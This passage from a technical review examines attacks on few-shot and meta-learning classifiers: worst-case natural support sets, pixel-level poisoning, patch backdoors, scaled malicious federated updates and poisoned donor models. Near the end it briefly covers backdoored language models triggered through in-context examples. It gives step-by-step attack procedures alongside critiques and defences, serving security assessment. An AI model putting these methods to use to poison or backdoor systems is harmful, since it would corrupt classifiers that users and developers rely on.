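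The attacker may not need to know the rest of the task either. The single-class attack by Tan and colleagues remained highly successful when they changed the other classes in the task, though less so when they also replaced the support images of the attacked class. Their paper and *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* both use "transferability" to mean this transfer to new tasks on the same model, so a high figure from either is not evidence that an attack works on an unseen model. If the extractor is public, however, the attacker needs transfer to new tasks rather than to new models.

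Knowing the extractor doesn't guarantee a strong attack. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the extractor, the training data and the training procedure, and let it add poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. With no limit on how the images looked, accuracy dropped by 29.5% when the classifier was trained on the dataset used to train the extractor, and by 39.4% when it was trained on a new one. But these images were meaningless patterns that a simple filter or a person glancing at them would catch. When the images had to resemble real ones, accuracy dropped by only 2.5% and 4.4%.

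Lu and colleagues used training sets far larger than a few-shot support set. In a support set of 25 images, 3% is less than one image. Their result is still a good reason to doubt that an attacker with CLIP could ruin any classifier built on it by slightly altering a few images. The joint attack with a strict pixel limit still needs testing on these systems.

Some feature extractors are available only as a paid service. For example, Wang and colleagues built few-shot text classifiers on feature vectors from Google and OpenAI services. An attacker can't download such an extractor's weights or compute gradients through it, but can buy feature vectors from the same service and see how far each change to an input moves its vector.

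Querying the target model is already very effective for evasion. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) used the target's answers to adjust each surrogate's weight. With an average of about three queries per image, they made ordinary classifiers give a chosen wrong label more than 90% of the time. There seems to be no published equivalent for few-shot support sets. If a service lets anyone upload a support set and test the resulting classifier, an attacker could try out poisoned sets on the real target with little effort. An assessor should therefore include queries in the threat model for such a service, even if its weights are secret.

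## Unaltered examples that do the same damage

The attacks described so far change pixels, but an attacker who can choose which images enter the support set may not need to. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched ordinary, correctly labelled photographs for the combinations that make a few-shot classifier least accurate. With one image per class, they found combinations that brought average accuracy below 8% for every algorithm they tried, on five-way tasks where random guessing would give 20%.

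### Searching real photographs

Each class in their benchmarks has 600 images. For every task, Agarwal and colleagues set aside 200 random images per class as queries and kept the other 400 as candidates for the support set. The search then goes as follows:

1. Fill the support set with random candidates from the right classes.
2. Take one place in the set, such as the single snail in a one-shot task, and try every unused snail in it. Each time, let the system adapt and measure its accuracy on the queries.
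3. Keep the snail that gives the lowest accuracy and move on to the next place.
4. After the last place, go through them all again, starting from the set found so far.

Agarwal and colleagues made three passes. (Their pseudocode draws a new random set at the start of each pass, but their text describes each pass as continuing from the last.)

A one-shot task has 400⁵ possible support sets, about 10 trillion, and the search tests only 6,000 of them in three passes. Like the gradient-based attacks, it may miss the worst case. But it doesn't need gradients, only a system that accepts support sets and returns predictions. On one graphics card, a pass against MetaOptNet took about 3 minutes with one shot and 43 minutes with ten.

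The classes in one task were snails, red peppers, beds, plains and telephones. With an ordinary snail in the support set, accuracy was 73.5%. Choosing the worst snail lowered it to 53.8%, also choosing the worst red pepper lowered it to 37%, and choosing the worst example for all five classes lowered it to 2.9%.

### Six algorithms, three benchmarks

The benchmarks were miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100. The last two both divide the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 between training and testing, and FC100 does so in a way that makes the test classes less like the training classes. Besides MAML and Prototypical Networks, Agarwal and colleagues tested Meta-Curvature, a variant of MAML that also learns how to transform its gradients; R2D2, which fits a ridge regression to the extracted features; and MetaOptNet with either a ridge regression or a support vector machine (SVM). On CIFAR-FS, the accuracies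 in percent were:

| Algorithm | 1-shot: average | Worst | 5-shot: average | Worst | 10-shot: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 56.5 | 5.9 | 70.5 | 13.9 | 70.9 | 26.3 |
| Meta-Curvature | 47.8 | 4.7 | 70.2 | 9.3 | 70.6 | 17.0 |
| Prototypical Networks | 63.8 | 5.1 | 80.1 | 18.3 | 83.0 | 27.3 |
| R2D2 | 68.9 | 6.1 | 82.3 | 14.7 | 85.7 | 29.3 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge | 71.2 | 5.2 | 84.2 | 16.8 | 86.8 | 32.1 |
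| MetaOptNet, SVM | 70.8 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 14.9 | 87.1 | 22.2 |

("Worst" is the accuracy with the worst set found for each task, averaged over 500 one-shot tasks or 100 of the others.)

More examples per class help, but not much considering that the attacker must then find ten bad images for each class. They help even less on the other two benchmarks, where the worst ten-shot accuracies were 8% to 12% on FC100 and 10% to 21% on miniImageNet.

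The same search can be used to find the best set instead of the worst. For Prototypical Networks on CIFAR-FS, the best single image per class gave 84.9% accuracy, slightly more than ten random images per class.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues see no difference between methods that adapt the whole network and methods that adapt only the last layer. They attribute the relatively high five-shot figure for Prototypical Networks to a failed search on one task. That can't be the whole explanation, because one task in 100 can change the average by at most one point. But the lead of Prototypical Networks over MetaOptNet with ridge regression is small enough to be chance.

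### The baseline that a poisoning test needs

Xu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one-step MAML on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks to 16.2% by altering ten of the 25 images. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a similar MAML network to 10.2% on the same kind of task without altering any images. Low accuracy under attack is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the perturbation caused the damage.

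Comparing the two results directly isn't fair, because Agarwal and colleagues chose all 25 images and Xu and colleagues changed only ten. An assessor can make the comparison fair by allowing both methods the same number of changes. For example, if the poisoning attack may alter five images, the search for natural examples may replace five images with genuine ones, and the assessor scores both on the same fresh queries. Any extra damage from the poisoning attack is then due to the perturbation. If there is none, neither a limit on pixel changes nor a filter that looks for signs of tampering protects against an attacker who can choose the images. The same comparison makes sense for tabular models, with genuine rows in place of photographs.

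Someone who publishes a convenient album of cat photos is well placed to choose which images a few-shot system learns from, and so is an insider who picks the images for labelling. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes a precedent in ordinary training, where the attacker changes only the order in which a network receives its data.

A person checking the images might not notice anything wrong. Agarwal and colleagues looked at several of the worst sets and found them correctly labelled and mostly representative. In one, only a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a grey-scale picture of a plain seemed likely to cause problems. But they judged only a handful of sets themselves, and did not test whether independent reviewers could pick out the bad ones.

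#### What the search has to know

The search requires 1,000 labelled queries per task. Few-shot users don't have that many labels, and would hardly need few-shot learning if they did, so they can't run the search to rule out a bad set. An attacker with a large collection of labelled images of the same classes can use the search to find a bad set.

Agarwal and colleagues also report accuracy on the same queries that guided the search, which makes the worst sets look somewhat worse than they are. With one shot the effect can't be large. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from the true one, can cover all 10 trillion possible sets at once. It puts the accuracy on new images at most 13 points above the measured figure, with 95% confidence for any one task, so a set measured at 5% would still do worse than guessing. With ten shots there are too many possible sets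 for this bound to be useful, so an assessor would need new queries.

Agarwal and colleagues do not report whether a set of examples that ruins one system also ruins another. They searched separately on each system, so their figures apply to an attacker who has the victim's system or can query it thousands of times.

#### Bad luck is much milder

Agarwal and colleagues present their result as a danger even without an adversary. I think the evidence for this is weaker. They concede that damaging examples are not prevalent, and their count of bad sets doesn't measure how common such sets are, because their search keeps moving towards bad sets and so tests many of them. In one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets tested scored below 50%.

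Random draws give a better idea of the risk from bad luck. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, ran 500 random one-shot tasks on miniImageNet with a method that averages about 69% accuracy. The worst task scored 37.3%, which is a serious failure for a user who gets only one draw, but far above 5%. Part of the drop must come from some tasks having harder classes.

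Fu and colleagues also explain a trap in the published tables. Papers often print the margin of error of the average, Z, which shrinks as the number of tasks n grows, when the reader wants the standard deviation between tasks:

σ = Z · √n / 1.96

Agarwal and colleagues report standard deviations of 10.85 points for MAML's one-shot average on CIFAR-FS and 0.71 for that of Prototypical Networks, which would make Prototypical Networks about 15 times more consistent. If the 0.71 is instead a margin of error over the 1,000 tasks, the method's standard deviation is about 11.5 points, close to MAML's.

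Few-shot systems that use large pre-trained extractors are still sensitive to the support set. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses DINOv2 and DINOv3 to detect anomalies in images, reports that the choice of support set often changes performance as much as the choice of method. *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) found that the choice of examples matters more for MAML and for language models that learn from examples in their input than for few-shot fine-tuning. Neither paper searched for the worst possible support set, and it seems no one has published such a search on these extractors.

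A test that needs less computation is enough for accidental failures. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws 20 support sets for each dataset and reports the average of the worst four alongside the overall mean. An assessor could use the worst-four average to show the effect of bad luck, and the worst case found by search to show what an attacker could do.

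### Separable classes can still be too close

Agarwal and colleagues attribute their findings to narrow margins between classes. On a CIFAR-FS test task, a linear classifier trained on MetaOptNet's features for all 400 candidates per class scored 94.3%, so the features separated the classes almost completely. With only the worst example of each class, accuracy was 2.9%, because the margins were too narrow for one example per class to determine the boundary.

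A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the extractor describes each image by two numbers, u and v. Images of class A have v = 0 and are spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 10. Images of class B have v = 1 and are spread evenly between u = 4 and u = 14. The line v = 0.5 separates them perfectly. Given one example of each class, a Prototypical Network or an SVM puts the boundary halfway between the two examples, at right angles to the line joining them:

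| A's example | B's example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| u = 5 (average) | u = 9 (average) | 71% |
| u = 7 | u = 7 | 100% |
| u = 10 | u = 4 | 31% |

In the last row, A's example has a higher u than B's, although A's images generally have a lower u, so the classifier does worse than guessing. Both examples are genuine, and each lies at the edge of its class. MetaOptNet's extractor produces 2,560 numbers per image, so two examples can differ misleadingly in many more directions.

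*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) makes this account more precise for random examples by bounding the error of a nearest-prototype classifier with at least ten examples per class. The main term is four times the variance of a class along the line between the two class centres, divided by the squared distance between the centres. Spread in other directions matters only because it makes the estimated centres less accurate, and this effect shrinks as the number of examples grows. The paper also finds that self-supervised pre-training greatly reduces the spread along that line but leaves a lot of spread in other directions. This helps average accuracy, but with only a few examples per class, an attacker could probably use the remaining spread to tilt the boundary.

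### Checking the theorem

Agarwal and colleagues support the margin account with a theorem about two classes whose features form spherical Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The centres lie at distance μ on either side of the origin, and σ is the standard deviation in each direction. Take any t > 0 and set

r = d + √(2dt) + 2t

By the theorem, if μ = rσ, a boundary drawn from one random example of each class has an error rate of at most Φ(−r), with probability at least (1 − e⁻ᵗ)². Here Φ(−r) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −r.

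This is a sufficient condition, so it guarantees that widely separated classes are safe but implies nothing about closer ones. Agarwal and colleagues take it to suggest that a system will be sensitive to its examples unless the separation is this large, but that doesn't follow.

The proof uses a ball of radius rσ around each centre. If the balls are far enough apart, any boundary drawn from one point in each ball separates the two balls. An image is then misclassified only if it lies more than rσ from its centre towards the boundary, which has probability at most Φ(−r). The other quantity needed is the probability that both examples fall inside their balls.

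Two steps need repair. The proof needs μ to be at least 2rσ to keep the balls on opposite sides, but the theorem sets μ = rσ. The theorem can't be right as stated, because even the ideal boundary would then have an error rate of Φ(−μ/σ) = Φ(−r), so two random examples would have to produce the ideal boundary.

The other mistake makes the theorem far too demanding. An example lies in its ball if its distance from the centre is at most rσ. The chi-squared distribution describes the square of that distance (divided by σ²), so the probability to look up is that of a value of at most r². The proof uses r. A standard tail bound, which *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (2022) quotes from Laurent and Massart, then gives a sufficient radius:

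r² = d + 2√(dt) + 2t

So r grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, and μ = 2rσ is enough. For d = 2,560 and t = 3, which gives a probability of about 90%, the published theorem requires μ = 2,690σ, while the corrected version requires only 105σ.

The corrected argument also covers an attacker who chooses examples from a pool. μ only has to rise to about 108σ for all 400 candidates in both classes to lie in their balls with 95% probability. When they all do, no choice from the pool can produce a bad boundary.

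Even this is excessive for random examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) shows that in a similar Gaussian model one random example can be enough when the separation, measured in units of σ, grows only with the fourth root of the dimension. With 2,560 dimensions and μ = 10σ, a direct calculation gives an average error of 1% to 2%. In the theory that *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* applies to brain data, few-shot error even falls as a class varies along more independent directions, other things being equal.

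Real features don't form spherical clouds, so none of these figures predicts how far apart the classes of a real system must be. The evidence for the margin account comes mainly from the experiments, and the theorem adds little to it.

### Training on the worst sets

Adversarial training, best known as a defence against perturbed images, exposes a system during training to the inputs that hurt it most. Agarwal and colleagues tried it with natural images. They took meta-learners that had finished ordinary meta-training and trained them for another 60,000 tasks, using the search to find the worst examples for each task. (Their main text has these examples replacing the random support images, while their appendix describes them as query data. The first would teach the system to adapt from bad examples, and is presumably what they meant.)

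The worst-case one-shot accuracies before and after, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Algorithm | Training classes: before | After | New classes: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | R2D2 | 13.8 | 46.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet, ridge | 77.8 | 90.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet, SVM | 9.7 | 93.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| FC100 | R2D2 | 9.0 | 45.0 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet, ridge | 14.3 | 79.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
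| FC100 | MetaOptNet, SVM | 18.1 | 90.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The training stopped the search from finding a seriously damaging set for MetaOptNet on tasks made from the training classes, but it gave essentially no protection on new classes.

After adversarial training, MetaOptNet's features for images of each training class formed a tight cluster, far from the others. In one task made from these classes, even the worst examples gave 99.4% accuracy, because almost any image in a tight cluster represents its class well. Images of new classes remained more spread out, and the worst examples in a test task gave 5.7%. This is apparently because the extractor learned to group the 64 training classes of CIFAR-FS more tightly, which did not carry over to classes it had never seen. Training on many more classes might help, but Agarwal and colleagues did not try it.

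Their results support the margin account, since the system became robust only where the clusters became tight and well separated. They also show that testing on the training classes can be misleading. Before adversarial training, MetaOptNet with ridge regression had a worst-case accuracy of 77.8% on the training classes of CIFAR-FS, but only 5.2% on the new ones.

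## Hidden triggers and poisoned meta-training

Most of the attacks described so far make a classifier worse on ordinary images, so a user with a few spare images to test it on might notice. A backdoor reduces accuracy on ordinary images much less and takes effect mainly when an image contains the attacker's trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor in one task through its support set, or in the meta-learner's parameters θ through meta-training.

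### Why ordinary backdoors fail with 25 images

A backdoor needs a high success rate, which is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label, and the classifier must stay accurate on clean images. Liu and colleagues tried seven existing backdoor methods on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks and found that none of them achieved both. In the simplest method, BadNet, the attacker pastes a pattern onto images from other classes and labels them as the target class. Refool also uses wrong labels, but its trigger looks like a reflection. TUAP keeps the correct labels and adds a visible optimised pattern. The victims included Baseline++, which trains a new final layer on the support images. The results for these methods and for Liu and colleagues' own attack, in percent, were:

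| Victim and measure | No attack | BadNet | Refool | TUAP | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++, backdoor success | 19.2 | 36.2 | 69.8 | 34.8 | 89.1 |
| Baseline++, clean accuracy | 71.4 | 64.4 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| MAML, backdoor success | 18.1 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
| MAML, clean accuracy | 65.2 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Prototypical Networks, backdoor success | 17.3 | 20.6 | 17.1 | not tested | 60.1 |
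| Prototypical Networks, clean accuracy | 69.9 | 49.9 | 51.1 | not tested | 61.6 |

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary triggers barely change an image's feature vector, so triggered and clean images lie close together. A network can learn this small difference from a large training set, but with 25 images it tends to fit either the clean or the triggered images at the expense of the other. The classifier doesn't learn the trigger if the attacker poisons only a few images, and it learns the real classes badly if the attacker poisons many.

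Ordinary backdoors are also easy to spot in a small set. One mislabelled image per class makes up 20% of the data, and a person looking through 25 photographs will probably notice a wolf labelled "bowl".

### Attracting one class and repelling the others

Liu and colleagues' attack hides the trigger from the support set altogether. It goes as follows:

1. The attacker optimises a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which covers under 4% of the image, so that pasting it onto any image moves the feature vector as far as possible from its original position.
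2. The attacker slightly alters the support images of the target class, by at most 8/255 per pixel, to bring their feature vectors closer to those of the same images with the patch.
3. The attacker alters the support images of the other classes by up to the same amount, to move their feature vectors further from those of their patched versions.
4. The victim adapts to these images, which all have correct labels and no visible patch. Later, the attacker pastes the patch onto a query image.

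Write h for the feature extractor, d for the cosine distance between two feature vectors, x for a support image, x_p for the same image with the patch, and x′ for the slightly altered image. The two objectives are:

target class: minimise d(h(x′), h(x_p)) + λ₁ d(h(x′), h(x))

other classes: maximise d(h(x′), h(x_p)) − λ₂ d(h(x′), h(x))

The second term in each keeps the altered image's features close to those of the original, which protects accuracy on clean images. When Liu and colleagues lowered λ₁ from 2.5 to 1.0, the attack's success rate rose from 84.8% to 94.4% and clean accuracy fell from 65.6% to 63.1%.

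A Prototypical Network with two features illustrates why the attacker optimises the patch first. Suppose the target class has its prototype at (0, 0) and another class has its prototype at (4, 0). The patch adds p to the second feature, which is zero for every clean image. A patched image of the other class lies at (4, p) and still gets the correct label, however large p is. Now suppose the altered support images move the target prototype to (0, 1) and the other to (4, −1). The squared distances from the patched image to these prototypes are 16 + (p − 1)² and (p + 1)², so it gets the target label if p is greater than 4. A patch that adds 3 therefore fails, but one that adds 10 works. Clean images at (0, 0) and (4, 0) keep their correct labels. If the attacker moved only the target prototype, p would have to exceed 8.5. If the attacker moved only the other prototype, p would have to exceed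 7.5.

In the experiments, too, altering both groups worked best. Against Baseline++, altering only the five images of the target class gave a success rate of 54.0%, altering only the other 20 gave 73.8%, and altering all 25 gave 89.1%. The headline rate of 89.1% therefore requires an attacker who supplies the whole support set and has the victim's feature extractor. The 54.0% rate is more relevant to someone who publishes an album of one class, though that person would also need the extractor.

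The backdoor also reduces clean accuracy more than Liu and colleagues suggest when they call it well preserved. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points for MAML, 5.9 for Baseline++ and 8.3 for Prototypical Networks. On six other few-shot methods, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 60.4% to 87.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.4 to 15.4 points. A user with a single task might not notice even the largest loss, because they have no clean version of the classifier for comparison.

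Part of the attack's success may come from the patch itself, because a patch optimised to move features as far as possible could confuse even a classifier that has never seen a poisoned image. The attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time after ten rounds of fine-tuning on the clean originals of the support images, which makes this more plausible. The poisoned images clearly matter too, since success ranged from 54% to 89% depending on which images the attacker altered. An assessor can separate the two effects by pasting the optimised patch onto queries for a classifier that adapted to clean images.

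The attack's success rate rose from 36.6% with a patch of 6 × 6 pixels to 99.1% with one of 26 × 26, which covers almost a tenth of the picture. Even with one image per class, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time.

### One malicious update to a shared model

Liu and colleagues assume that the feature extractor is clean. Chen and colleagues study an attacker who corrupts the shared model during federated meta-training, and so doesn't need access to a victim's support set. In each round, the central server sends θ to some of the users, who improve it on their own tasks. The server then adds a weighted sum of their updates (the changes they made) to θ. The users train with Reptile, a relative of MAML that fine-tunes copies of the model on several tasks and moves θ part of the way towards the average of those copies.

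The federation had four users, one of them malicious, and the server used three updates per round. Honest users first trained the model to a good standard. Then the attacker took part in exactly one round:

1. The attacker picks a target class and a backdoor class. On miniImageNet these were the arctic fox and the yawl, a kind of sailing boat.
2. The attacker adds a visual key to some pictures of yawls and labels them "arctic fox".
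3. The attacker meta-trains a copy of the shared model on tasks that always include the target class, with some of these mislabelled yawls among its examples. The other classes in each task are ordinary, so the model remains useful.
4. The attacker multiplies the resulting update by three and sends it to the server.

If the server gives each update a weight of one third, the multiplication almost replaces the shared model with the attacker's. Let θ_a be the attacker's parameters and u₂ and u₃ the honest updates:

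θ_new = θ + ⅓[3(θ_a − θ) + u₂ + u₃] = θ_a + ⅓(u₂ + u₃)

The honest updates are likely to be small, because the model had already learned well before the attack.

Chen, Babakniya and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-learning*, extended the experiment to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Here the key was a black cowboy hat, and the model learned to mistake one man wearing it for another person. The results across the two papers, in percent, were:

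| Measure | Omniglot | miniImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new tasks, before the attack | over 99 | over 60 | about 85 |
| Accuracy on new tasks, after the attack | over 98 | 50 | about 85 |
| Backdoor success on the attacker's own images | 78 | 74 | 98 |
| Backdoor success on new images | 77 | 55 | 90 |
| Backdoor success on new images, after more honest training | 50 | 48 | 67 |

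The last row shows the results after 50 further rounds by honest users on Omniglot and 100 on the other two collections. The attack also lowered ordinary accuracy on miniImageNet by 10 points, and a developer who tested the model after each round would probably notice the drop.

This backdoor is narrower than Liu and colleagues' patch. It works only if the victim's task includes the target class and someone submits a keyed image from the backdoor class. Chen and colleagues measured success only on tasks that included the target, so the success rate across all tasks in a real federation would be much lower. An attacker can cover more tasks by using several target and backdoor classes. The federation was also very small. In a test with eight users on CelebA, success on new images was still 70% after 100 honest rounds, but neither paper tried hundreds of users.

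### Why clean examples leave the backdoor in place

A backdoor can survive in a few-shot system even though the system adapts to new, clean examples for every task. When Chen and colleagues let users fine-tune for 500 steps instead of the usual 50, the attack's success rate on new images stayed at about 50% on miniImageNet and above 80% on Omniglot.

The likely reason is that the clean support images contain no key. The loss on them doesn't depend on how the network processes a keyed yawl, so fine-tuning is unlikely to change that processing much. During fine-tuning, the network learns which of its five outputs stands for arctic foxes in the new task. If the feature extractor already gives keyed yawls and foxes similar feature vectors, the yawls will get the same label as the foxes.

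Clean examples help more when they directly contradict the backdoor. When the user's task included correctly labelled yawls, the backdoor worked on 32% of new miniImageNet images right after the attack, compared with 50% when honest users had seen yawls only in earlier training. Even then, none of the correctly labelled yawls had the key, so the model had no example of the right label for a yawl with the key.

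One finding in *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict these results. The paper studies personalised federated learning, in which each user adapts a shared model to private data. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, earlier backdoor attacks did not survive this adaptation. One possible explanation is that a user with plenty of local data changes the model far more than a few-shot user with 25 images does.

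Lyu and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive personalisation. The attacker optimises the trigger together with the model, so that learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task produce similar gradients. As a result, fine-tuning on clean data does little to undo the backdoor. The attack worked against ten personalisation methods, including Per-FedAvg, a federated form of MAML. So users can't rely on adaptation to remove a backdoor, even where it removes simpler ones.

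### Classifying by similarity to the support set

Chen and colleagues proposed a defence that each user can apply without seeing anyone else's updates. It is based on matching networks, which label a query by comparing it with the support images. The user discards the shared model's final classification layer, keeps its feature extractor and predicts

ŷ = Σ a(x, x_k) y_k

where the sum runs over the support images x_k with labels y_k, and the weight a(x, x_k) grows with the similarity between the feature vectors of the query x and the support image. The attacker has no influence over this comparison rule, which the user trains locally, but can still have corrupted the feature extractor. The user therefore mixes the extractor's weights with random ones before fine-tuning:

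θ′ = 0.3θ + 0.7θ_random

On Omniglot and miniImageNet, the defence cut the backdoor's success rate to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy on new Omniglot tasks stayed above 96%, but on miniImageNet it fell from about 50% to about 35%. In the 2022 experiments on CelebA, the defence only cut the success rate from about 100% to about 50%.

Much of this protection comes from the random weights. When Chen and colleagues kept them but used ordinary fine-tuning instead of the similarity rule, backdoor success was about as low on Omniglot as with the rule, and it fell to 30% on miniImageNet. On CelebA it fell to between 20% and 30%, lower than with the similarity rule, but ordinary accuracy also dropped from over 70% to about 60%. With the similarity rule and less randomness (a weight of 0.6 on θ), the backdoor survived on Omniglot and succeeded about 90% of the time on CelebA. Classifying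 by similarity seems to help on miniImageNet, but the experiments don't support it as a defence on its own.

A server that can see individual updates has a less demanding option, which is to take the median of the users' changes to each parameter instead of the average. If two honest users propose changes of 0.01 and −0.02 to a parameter and the attacker proposes 0.90, the average is about 0.30 but the median is 0.01. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this stopped the one-round attack with only a minor loss of accuracy. However, updates can reveal private training data, and encryption schemes that hide them from the server also prevent it from computing the median. The method also works best against attackers who exaggerate their updates. Lyu and colleagues report that their attack got past four server-side defences, including a trimmed average that discards extreme values.

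### Learning from other people's models

A developer without suitable data can meta-train using models that other people have published. In this approach, called data-free meta-learning, the developer collects many small classifiers and reconstructs training images from each. An optimiser adjusts synthetic images until the classifier assigns them the desired labels, and these images become the support and query sets of a practice task. Anyone who gets a bad classifier into the collection therefore controls one of the practice tasks.

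Hu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of bad model in *Task-Distributionally Robust Data-Free Meta-Learning*. The first had false labels, so its publisher claimed that it classified everyday objects when it actually classified satellite images, skin lesions, chest X-rays, handwritten characters or digits. The publisher of the second claimed that it worked well, but its accuracy was below 25%, so the images reconstructed from it were distorted or showed the wrong features.

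Their defence gives each model a trust weight and picks models with high weights for training. After each update, the system measures the meta-learner's accuracy on two validation tasks made of real images. If accuracy is better than its past average, the weights of the models just used go up, and otherwise they go down. The developer therefore needs a little trustworthy data. The accuracies on 5-way 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, in percent, were:

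| Bad models in the collection | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, no selection | 49.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 43.6 | 41.7 |
| False labels, with selection | 51.1 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 44.8 |
| False accuracy, no selection | 49.9 | 48.5 | 47.2 | 44.9 | 43.0 |
| False accuracy, with selection | 51.5 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 45.9 |

Selection recovers about 1.6 to 3.2 points. Hu and colleagues report gains of 2.2 to 3.8 points, but these are relative to an older method and include other improvements. With only honest models, the same framework reached 55.3% to 57.1%, so selection doesn't appear to restore full accuracy even when 10% of the models are bad.

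Some of the remaining loss may come from having fewer models to learn from rather than from the bad models' influence. Hu and colleagues report that the system eventually learned to choose almost only trustworthy models. If the collection stays at 100 models and 80 are bad, perfect selection leaves only 20. Training on those 20 alone would show the best result any selection method could achieve, and the defence is hard to judge without that figure.

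When satellite images are falsely labelled as animals, the harm probably comes mainly from the images being poor practice for recognising everyday objects, rather than from the labels being false. A meta-learner uses labels to tell apart the classes within one task, so a task with five kinds of satellite image remains consistent if they are named after five animals. A wrong name could cause confusion, however, in the extra tasks that Hu and colleagues' framework builds by combining classes from different models.

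These bad models are also cruder than what an attacker might build. Hu and colleagues did not optimise any of them to maximise harm, and none had a backdoor. The selection method rewards accuracy on clean tasks, so nothing in it would exclude a backdoored model that supplied useful practice tasks. It is not known whether a backdoor would carry over into the reconstructed images.

### Altered tasks in ordinary meta-training

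There is very little direct evidence about poisoning in ordinary meta-training, where one developer holds all the data. No one seems to have published an experiment that alters some of a few-shot image classifier's training tasks and measures the harm on clean new tasks. Rezaei and Liu expected such attacks to be trickier than poisoning single examples.

The closest direct attack is in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a version of MAML that learns a starting policy for many tasks. Their attacker breaks into the link between the simulator and the learner and multiplies the rewards by a factor δ. MAML collects rewards twice for each task, first to adapt the policy and then to evaluate the result, and the attacker can corrupt either set.

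Corrupting the second set is trivial. With δ = −1, the learner searches for the starting point that gives the worst adapted policy. If the attacker corrupts only the first set, the learner solves

maximise over θ: the average of J(θ + αδ∇J(θ))

where J is the true expected reward on a task and α is the step size. When δ is negative, this favours a starting point that does well after a step in the wrong direction. Once the attack is over, the system adapts with honest rewards and steps the other way. Li and colleagues found that small changes to the rewards could significantly degrade performance. However, their attacker is an intruder who can interfere throughout training, which is a much stronger position than contributing a few bad tasks.

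Experiments with random label errors show the effect of careless labelling, but a deliberate attacker would choose the most harmful errors. *Meta-learning with an Adaptive Task Scheduler* (2021) corrupts the support labels of some training tasks but keeps their query labels clean. Its method learns how often to use each task and gave most of the noisy tasks little weight. This is probably a mild test, since a task with bad support labels and correct query labels also trains the meta-learner to handle bad support sets. *Data-Efficient and Robust Task Selection for Meta-Learning* (2024) swaps labels between classes before dividing each task, so both the support and query labels can contain errors. Wrong query labels are more dangerous because they directly change the objective used to train the meta-learner.

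Theoretical results are clearer, but they cover a much simpler problem. *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020) considers tasks that each require fitting a linear formula to a few examples. There are only k possible formulas, and the meta-learner must discover them from many tasks. An adversary may look at all the data and replace a fraction α of the tasks with anything.

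Their algorithm first finds the directions in which the formulas differ, then clusters the larger tasks to get a rough estimate of each formula, and finally assigns the smaller tasks to the clusters to refine the estimates. It can estimate every formula with an error of about ε if, ignoring logarithmic factors,

α ≤ constant × ε/k

No algorithm can do fundamentally better, because the adversary can concentrate on one formula. If ten formulas are equally common and the adversary controls 1% of all tasks, it can supply roughly 10% of the tasks that seem to follow one of them. The overall share of bad tasks therefore understates the danger to one kind of task, much as the overall share of altered images can understate the danger to one class. The guarantee also requires ε to be below 1/k³, so with ten formulas the tolerable fraction of bad tasks is at most around one in 10,000, up to constants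 and logarithms. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, whose tasks rarely fall into a few distinct groups.

An attacker can also corrupt a finished model before passing it on. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), the attacker fine-tunes a language model on clean and triggered examples of one task, while keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original. The trigger then works when a user teaches the model that task through examples in its input. As with poisoned meta-training, the user's examples can be clean, but the attacker must supply the model or control its distribution.

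### How far the damage spreads

A poisoned support set can do severe damage, but only to one task. Corrupting meta-training can affect every later task, but the average harm in existing experiments is smaller. In Hu and colleagues' tests without selection, raising the share of falsely labelled models from 10% to 80% lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points. A federated backdoor also reaches every user, but it harms only those whose tasks include the target class.

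Poisoned meta-training is harder to repair than a poisoned support set. The victim of a poisoned support set can collect new images and adapt again, but new images don't repair a corrupted θ. The developer must first discover the problem, then return to an earlier version or repeat the meta-training. Testing on clean tasks can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it would probably have missed the Omniglot backdoor, which lowered accuracy on new tasks by only about one point.

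## Models that learn from examples in their input

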